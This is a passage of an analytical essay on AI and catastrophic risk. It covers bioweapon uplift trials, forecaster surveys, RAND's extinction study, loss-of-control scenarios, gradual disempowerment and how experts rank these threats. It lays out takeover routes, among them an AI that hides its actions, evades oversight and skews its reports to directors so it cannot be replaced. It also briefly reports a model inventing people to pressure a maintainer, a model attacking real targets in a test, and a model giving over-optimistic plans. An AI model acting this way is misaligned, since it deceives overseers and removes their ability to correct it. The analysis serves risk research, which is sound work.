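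According to Olvera, the two mainly disagreed about how difficult that one step is and whether anybody would notice work at night. Removing Montague's filter for the difficult step raises his total to between 400 and 700. Removing only his last filter, for working in secret, raises it to between 4,000 and 7,000, close to Sharkey's figure for universities. So most of the gap comes from one judgement about how hard it is to work in secret.

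AI could affect some of these filters much more than others. A perfect AI tutor would give everyone the know-how, which would multiply Montague's total by ten and Sharkey's by three. It couldn't give anyone equipment or an empty building, though it might help a little with secrecy by shortening the project.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public test of AI as a laboratory tutor took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety filters.

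The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and could make as many attempts as they wanted. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before the random assignment, in how to use AI. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the trial's five tasks formed its core because together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In these tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that can't reproduce on its own. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

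| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the AI group would have come out ahead if two more of its members had finished.

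The other results mostly favour AI. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

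To get a better estimate from so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparison they had planned.

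The trial was also too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results therefore make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

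The trial is also a real example of a risk chain whose steps aren't independent. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the 12% who produced it without AI had passed two of the three core tasks. The third task was assembling DNA, which 18% of the internet group managed. If success at that had been unrelated to success at the other two, about 2% of the group would have completed all three (18% of 12%). The actual figure was three times that, because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others.

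These results don't show that 5% or 6% of beginners could make a weapon, because the participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work, or combine the tasks into one project. Active Site also says the virus in the trial is generally easier to make than some more dangerous ones. On the other hand, a determined attacker could spend far more than 156 hours and could ask other people for help, which the trial forbade.

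### Better on paper than at the bench

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biological problems and up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and on three of those, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

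Better models don't explain why these results differ from those of the laboratory trial. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the trials published since 2023, Zhang and colleagues' 57 novices used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The beginners in Cambridge also had these models. Models of the same generation therefore helped a great deal with problems on a screen, but much less with laboratory work on cells.

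Anthropic found a similar contrast in its early trials. In one series, people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. But in a 2024 trial of basic laboratory work with eight people, Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, even with only the internet, so Claude had little room to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. That inference is reasonable for simple procedures, but the low completion rate in Cambridge suggests it doesn't extend to harder ones.

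At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the published totals are four for the o1 group and three for the internet group, though the description of the internet group's results adds up to only two. With so few people, neither comparison can show much. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, so the participants weren't relying on AI or the internet alone.

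During preparations for that pilot, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. They found the video and audio distracting and went back to reading text. ChatGPT's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines didn't have. Such errors may waste a beginner's time, because a beginner is less able to recognize them than someone who knows the machine.

### Can a test measure tacit knowledge?

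Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, believes AI has already weakened the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. His main evidence, which he described to podcast host Robert Wiblin in January 2026, is the Virology Capabilities Test. Test-takers read about or see an experiment that has gone wrong and have to explain why. Human specialists scored 22% on questions in their own areas, and teams of them scored about 40%. The best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%.

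This is strong evidence that models contain knowledge that specialists usually gain from experience, but weaker evidence that a beginner could use it. Hong and colleagues note that experts write such questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A beginner whose cell culture is dying may not notice the important detail, photograph the right thing or know what it is called. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture. Moulange himself says the test doesn't cover physical skills such as handling a pipette.

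Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and warn that safety assessments that treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a motivated person can learn difficult practical work, but Danzig thought recipes were less useful for growing bacteria than for chemistry.

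### What AI does for trained scientists

Moulange thinks the field has paid too much attention to beginners. He and Wiblin picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, similar to the one in Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain model. AI helps people in the middle of the curve most, because those at the bottom fail even with good advice and those at the top succeed without it. A typical example would be a doctoral student who knows one area of biology well but lacks a skill from another. Chan and colleagues likewise expect specialists in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

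Tests by Anthropic give this view some support. Moulange says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave little help to biologists with doctorates, Claude Opus 4 gave them meaningful help, and Claude Opus 4.5 brought them close to a limit that Anthropic had set in advance. The improvement continued in April 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in a trial on planning virology work, people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people who used the earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

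Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes two more exercises. In one, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least uplift in obtaining and producing the agent. Experts still found critical gaps in every plan.

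In the other exercise, which was defensive, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. No team did the exercise without AI, so the time saved is an expert guess. But even if the graders overestimated fivefold, the teams did about 14 days of work in two.

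After these tests, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team.

When Anthropic tested the next version, Mythos 5.1, it found no clear further gain for experts. In results published in September 2026, biologists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift. On the company's scale, a 2 means the model "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Biologists who had tested both versions rated the new one the same or lower. No expert gave it the top score, which would have meant it was equal to a world-leading expert.

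The company also repeated the crop exercise with five biologists. This time the specialists' teams did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With so few teams, one unusually good biologist can reverse the ranking. But in both exercises, the model removed most of the advantage of having the right specialist, at least on paper.

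MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September results, objects that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on human judgements that may have come from fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons. Two rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a zero, so averaging their scores would give very little information about the model.

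### Are the laboratory results out of date?

The most obvious complaint about the Cambridge trial is its age. Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote in a post for METR that four new leading models came out during the trial. The participants finished in August 2025, and a year later the best models were far more capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, can beat experts at some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Anthropic was worried enough at launch to redirect almost all biology questions to a weaker model.

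Newer models would probably have helped with assembling DNA in Cambridge by giving better answers about which materials to use. Participants there often got wrong answers, so the AI group made its first requests sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right materials. However, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some techniques best by watching someone do them. A model that knows more biology won't necessarily teach those techniques any better.

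This reply supports some caution about assuming that laboratory skill has risen as fast as test scores. It doesn't show what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026, and newer trials don't yet show this either. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. That comparison helps in deciding whether a release adds to the danger, but the trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

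Righetti would like a large trial of several models about every six months. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, and he says one leading set of biology test questions cost more. Finding people to run such trials is harder than funding them, because this one took a team of four more than a year. Meanwhile, he wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

### Are beginners the wrong people to test?

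If Moulange is right about the S-shaped curve, a trial with undergraduates could find almost no effect while AI was already helping graduate students a great deal. By the time beginners could do the work, more skilled people might have been able to do it for years. The scientists described in Anthropic's threat report also fit his view better than they fit the idea of a novice with a chatbot. None of the report's biological cases involved the company's most capable class of models.

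The best argument for testing beginners is that there are many more of them than specialists. Suppose a country has 200 million beginners and 20,000 specialists, and one person in a million in each group attempts an attack each year. Beginners would make 200 attempts a year, and specialists would make one every 50 years. If AI raises a specialist's chance of success from 10% to 50%, it adds 0.008 successful attacks a year. If it raises a beginner's chance from zero to one in 10,000, it adds 0.02. If Amodei is right that people with the ability rarely have the motive, the difference would be even larger.

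But the result reverses if the beginner's chance rises only to one in a million, which adds 0.0002 successes a year. No trial of practical size can distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million. Beginners are easier to study than experts, because researchers can recruit a hundred with similarly little experience, whereas two virologists may have quite different skills. That was a practical reason to start with beginners, but it doesn't show that they are the greater danger. Righetti accepts that many important threats involve experts and wants researchers to begin piloting trials with them now, even though success is harder to define when a team is trying to make something new.

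### Can people who need help recognise bad advice?

Better answers are of limited use to beginners who can't tell them from worse ones, which weakens the case that impressive test scores show a danger from beginners. In the Cambridge trial, the AI group's belief that AI was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while a growing share of the internet group thought it would have helped them. People who used the models more didn't do better with the cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices either failed to get the best answers or didn't recognise them.

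The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic says one weakness of Mythos 5.1 is that it tends to make mistakes that take a lot of expertise to catch. The model gave testers optimistic plans and told them that real obstacles weren't a problem. It readily changed the plans when testers objected, but a beginner wouldn't know when to object.

Still, people can learn from failure without understanding the advice that caused it. A beginner whose cells die can tell that something went wrong, and in the Cambridge trial the AI group needed fewer attempts to keep their cells alive. But feedback isn't always enough. Participants assembling DNA could get their results checked within a day, and the AI group still did no better than the others.

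Developers may also make the user's judgement less important. Anthropic expects that better tools and prompts could largely prevent some of the errors its testers found in Mythos 5, such as invented references. If a model working alone does better than a novice using it, people may get better results by letting the model make more of the decisions. At present this works mainly for tasks done on a computer, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. If automated laboratories took over that work, a novice's inability to judge the model's advice would protect the public much less.

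### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave out motive, secrecy and everything that happens after the laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked people to estimate how uplift affects the risk of an outbreak. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who made their predictions before they knew the results of the Cambridge trial.

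Most of them expected AI to help far more than it did.

| Median prediction for completing all three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virology experts' estimates were the least accurate for both groups. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they were beginners, but there were only 17 of them, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

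Parry and colleagues then asked about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" includes accidents, such as a laboratory leak, so this is not a forecast of terrorism alone. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold.

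Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. So the trial surprised most respondents but changed their view of the danger only slightly. The answers also moved closer together, perhaps partly because respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts.

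Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk. If half the beginners succeeded, the median estimate rose to 1.3%.

These answers make sense if most of the risk doesn't depend on beginners. Suppose that, of the original 0.3%, accidents, states and skilled attackers account for 0.2 percentage points and less skilled attackers for 0.1. Making the less skilled attackers five times as successful gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%, and making them ten times as successful gives 1.2%, close to the survey's answer. The respondents may have reasoned differently, and a group's medians needn't match any one person's reasoning. But the example shows how a large gain in skill can make one kind of attack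 five times as likely while raising total risk by a much smaller factor.

Other specialists give higher figures. Moulange told Wiblin that he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%. Even the lower end is more than three times the survey's first median for 2028, which also covered outbreaks unrelated to AI.

After seeing the results, the respondents expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That would be slow progress compared with the rise in test scores, which Parry and colleagues say has been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations. By contrast, forecasters have so far tended to overestimate what beginners can do with the models in a laboratory.

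## Does the difficulty of weapons also limit an AI system acting on its own?

The beginners in the Cambridge trial had a laboratory and could do the physical work, but they lacked the skill to do it well. An AI system trying to make a weapon on its own might know more biology than the people running it, but it couldn't handle laboratory equipment itself. It would have to do any physical work through people, money or machines, and it would need the same scarce materials as anyone else.

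### Which barriers still apply

| Barrier | Person or small group | AI system acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Hard to get | Just as hard to get |
| Physical work | Can do it, often badly | Needs people or robots |
| Expertise | Usually missing | Possibly high in many fields at once |
| Patience | Often short | Doesn't get bored, but people may end the run |
| Numbers | Every recruit may talk | Can run more copies if it has the computing power |
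| Secrecy | Nobody can read the plotters' minds | The computers' owner may log everything, including its reasoning |
| Survival | An attacker may be willing to die | Needs electricity and repairs to continue |

Scarce material would keep the invented weapon A out of reach of nearly any AI system, however much it knew. Weapon B looks easier because its hardest step takes skill, but somebody still has to build it, and a beginner might fail even with the system's advice. The system might have to hire skilled people, who are the most likely to realise what they are making.

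A shortage of workers would limit an AI system much less. Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, describes a hacking group that used a lead AI agent to divide each job among other agents and found more than a dozen unknown flaws in network equipment within a month. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a future model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the response time of the physical world may limit them. Running more copies would speed up reading papers, for example, but not the growth of cells.

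The mismatch between motive and ability could disappear in an AI system, which can acquire an expert's knowledge without the stable personality and promising career that, in Amodei's view, restrain most human experts. If training gave a highly capable system a disposition to cause mass harm, for any of the reasons discussed earlier, that system would have both the motive and the ability.

That doesn't make such a disposition likely, but a single system with a one-in-four chance of success would be about as dangerous as all 30 human attempts in the earlier example combined.

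### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI system could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician. Vermeer (2025) explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. They didn't consider whether an AI system would try, and they didn't count a catastrophe that left survivors.

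The team studied three routes to extinction and found no plausible way for AI to cause it through the first, nuclear war. Even if an AI system launched all the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

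Engineered disease worried the RAND team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone infected, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to reach them too. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but couldn't rule it out.

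The third route was deliberately heating the planet with manufactured greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, could leave nowhere habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

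In all three cases, an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last requirement applies to an AI system but not to a suicidal terrorist, who needn't worry about who will run the power stations afterwards. An AI system that had to hunt down the survivors would still need electricity. RAND's team expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. Until robots can maintain that infrastructure, a system with any long-term goal has a practical reason to keep people alive, though no similar reason to leave them in charge.

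The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, makes a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published the following month. It argues that those who seize power rarely kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. An AI system that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means and over any period, if that was its goal.

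Conquest is different from extinction, but the Dutch figure makes conquest look too easy. Germany had an army in the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam. In the months that followed, its bombers killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, a much larger share of the national population than the Rotterdam bombing killed, and Britain did not surrender. Frightening people into submission usually takes ground forces, which an AI system would first have to obtain.

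The Observatory also objects that a superintelligent system needn't limit itself to the three routes RAND studied. This is the problem of unimagined events again, and studying three known routes can't solve it. But one reader commented that the Observatory's reply should have offered a concrete route. Without one, it is hard to say how much RAND's estimate should change. Vermeer's conclusion is also more cautious than the Observatory's title suggests. He writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day, though doing so would be immensely difficult.

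### Can an AI system act without a body?

Many sceptics think people confuse knowing how to do something with being able to do it. In *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, eurydicelives applies this to biology, where many of the obstacles are money, equipment and time. An AI system that used human helpers would need them to keep a long project secret, and one that used robots would need to build or take over a whole plant without anyone noticing. Each step adds a risk of detection, so the chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is very small. The blogger thinks a hostile AI system would choose digital weapons instead, because they are quicker, cheaper and less likely to fail.

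In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about society as a whole. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide "intelligence" into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the power even when AI is very capable, and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

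Amodei responds to the objection that AI systems lack bodies by noting that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. It suggests that an AI system that still depended on human labour could pay people or companies, influence leaders, or hack important infrastructure. Robots may also become more common, and a RAND paper on robotics warns that a single software update could make millions of them serve a hostile AI system.

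People can help with a plan without understanding it, as the Soviet programme Biopreparat showed. One reader of the sceptical blog post worries about a future in which AI designs most biological research and the lab workers who carry it out no longer understand it. A strange order would then attract much less attention.

But employees follow a remote manager's instructions because there is a real company behind them, with a bank account, a legal identity and a payroll. Biopreparat had the backing of a state. An AI system would have to acquire that kind of authority or fake it. In the best-documented attempt so far, Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer, but he rejected the code.

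So the reply shows that an AI system doesn't need a body, but not that knowledge alone is enough. The system also needs people to trust it or to obey somebody it influences. Criminals get that trust by deception, and an AI system might too. Companies and governments, which hand work to AI because it is useful, might also give the system authority.

### Losing control without a weapon

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could cause a catastrophic loss of control:

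- planning on its own over long periods
- hiding its actions
- evading oversight
- gaining access to real-world systems
- resisting shutdown

A system could improve at all five without getting any closer to a gram of plutonium.

Suppose an AI system runs a large company's purchasing. It can direct money to suppliers that cooperate with it and recommend copies of itself for other departments. If it also writes reports for the directors, it can influence what they believe about its work. By the time somebody proposes replacing it, the people who must approve the change may depend on its advice. The system could gain this influence through delegated decisions, money and persuasion, without ever breaking into a computer.

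A faster version would rely on hacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials after a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many participants thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Participants also wanted very different responses depending on whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI system was responsible.

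We can't use the exercise to estimate how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the agents' success into the scenario. But it illustrates how a government could lose control of events without facing a weapon of mass destruction. Vermeer, who had found that extinction would be so difficult to cause, wrote the report on the exercise with three other people.

### Gradual disempowerment

The slowest loss-of-control scenario involves no attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. People influence them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A government that relies on workers' taxes, and on soldiers who could refuse an order, has to keep many of those people reasonably content.

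AI could remove that need. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people making its decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Wages then fall, households have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what households want. The state gets more of its revenue from AI profits and can use AI for police work and administration, so it has less reason to listen to citizens. Culture may also change once AI systems produce most of what people read and watch and provide much of their companionship.

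Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome they describe, people remain prosperous but have little say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and other necessities, which could eventually lead to human extinction.

In the slow version, a civilisation could lose control passively, without any weapon or plot, and every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

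Kulveit and colleagues draw part of their evidence from *rentier states*, which live off oil or similar income and so can give less attention to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore survive if people build them early enough. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it hasn't faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

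Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario leaves out politics. The scenario includes feedback that speeds the decline of people's influence but none that slows it, such as people organising against the loss. Because people act on what they expect to happen, he expects movements and countermovements, different paths in different countries, and possibly serious conflict before the most advanced systems arrive.

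That is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so the opposition Jedlička expects would have a better chance early on than after most of the jobs had gone.

### Why weapon difficulty matters less here

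A militant group that wants to kill a million people has few ways to do it, and each requires a weapon, so knowing how hard those weapons are to make tells us much about the risk of misuse. Loss of control could happen by several routes, and a weapon is only one of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that the slow version of loss of control has no risk chain in the usual sense, because no single agent or event brings it about.

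Suppose militants can cause a catastrophe only with a particular weapon, and they have a one-in-1,000 chance of building it. If a government makes the weapon impossible to build, their chance of causing a catastrophe falls to zero. Now suppose a misaligned AI system has the same chance of building the weapon, and a separate one-in-20 chance of taking control through money, hacking and delegated authority. The same measure lowers the system's overall chance of causing a catastrophe only from about 5.1% to 5%.

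These figures are invented, and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would rate the second route as much harder. Who is right depends on what AI systems are disposed to do, how well people monitor them, and how much authority people give them, so research on uranium or laboratory skills can't settle the disagreement.

Weapons still affect how much damage a loss of control would do. A terrorist has to make or steal a weapon, whereas an AI system that already ran a country's armed forces would have whatever weapons that country had built. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Those measures would help whether the danger came from AI or from people.

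## Which threat do people put first, and what does that change in policy?

Vermeer's proposals would help against both hostile people and hostile AI systems. Many other safety measures help mainly against one or the other. Governments and companies have limited money, staff and political support, so which threat people put first affects which measures they ask for.

### The main rankings

Paul Christiano puts AI takeover first. He helped invent the technique that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, later led AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he means that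 AI systems would run the world as humans do now, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks many people could well die, and even if nobody did, he would consider it the end of human self-determination.

Geoffrey Hinton, who organised the lectures, worries about the gap in intelligence between people and AI. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he compares it to a five-year-old having to supervise an extremely tough adult. The comparison leaves out that people train AI systems, can read much of their reasoning and own the computers. But the two incidents in July showed that these advantages help little when nobody is monitoring the systems.

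The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this.

Amodei ranks misuse alongside loss of control. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing, then lists what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile goals of its own, terrorists might hire its citizens, or a dictator might own it. He wants people to treat biological misuse as "a first-class risk", even though it may seem obscure. But he says we should probably worry substantially more about powerful actors using AI to seize or hold power. Of these actors,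 he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

He wrote that in January 2026 and may have changed his mind since. In September he published another essay, which called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI development and warned that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Franzen (2026) describes this essay in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but is more afraid of people who use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

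Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought concentrate on AI-enabled coups, in which even perfectly aligned systems would obey the wrong people.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would start with resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They regard AI as a transformative technology, but they expect it to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they consider any plan unreliable if it depends on keeping such models away from dangerous people or on aligning every one of them. They see alignment as one defence among many and say resilience "must become central".

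### Why they disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The two estimates rest on slightly different assumptions, but together they suggest that he expects superintelligence to lead to a takeover about 30% of the time. Someone who accepted the 30% but saw only a 1% chance of superintelligence in the next year would put the takeover risk at 0.3%, the same as the forecasters' first median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. So a disagreement about speed alone can determine whether someone thinks a takeover is much more likely than a biological attack or about as likely.

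Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence for their slower forecast. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team sees a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks where success is easy to check. That gap is a reason to doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, though next year's models may do better. The gap is much less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can easily check whether it has broken into a computer.

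People also differ in how far they trust alignment. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Amodei was more hopeful in January, when he thought Anthropic could, within the year, train its model Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its "constitution", the document of values that guides its training. Six months later, Mythos 5 attacked real targets in about a fifth of its runs of AISI's test. The test was unusual, but the result is hard to reconcile with "almost never".

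More trust in alignment should make people worry more about whoever commands the systems, since a would-be dictator needs obedient ones.

People's rankings also depend on the worst outcome they consider. A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people means 100,000 expected deaths. A one-in-80,000 chance of human extinction means just as many. Extinction will therefore tend to come first if people consider it at all, but this reasoning shouldn't persuade someone who doubts that its probability is even one in 80,000.

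The hardest disagreement to settle is whether a permanent takeover by a human would be worse than one by an AI system. A human ruler needs breathable air and farmland, and probably wants some other people around. An AI system may need none of these once robots can maintain it, so humanity looks more likely to survive a human takeover.

A human takeover looks worse than an AI takeover when we consider who would carry it out. People who seize absolute power tend to be ruthless, whereas developers at least try to train AI systems to be kind. Some of that training might survive in a system that disobeyed them, though a system that had overthrown everyone would clearly not have absorbed all of it. Once rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse their orders, human tyranny could also last much longer than it used to. A dictator could leave instructions for AI systems to follow after his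 death.

Someone who cares above all about survival has good reason to fear AI takeover more, while someone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction may see little difference between the two threats. This ranking matters for policy because one way to control AI is to put it under a single government. That might make it easier to slow development and watch for misaligned systems, but a would-be dictator would then need to capture only one organisation.

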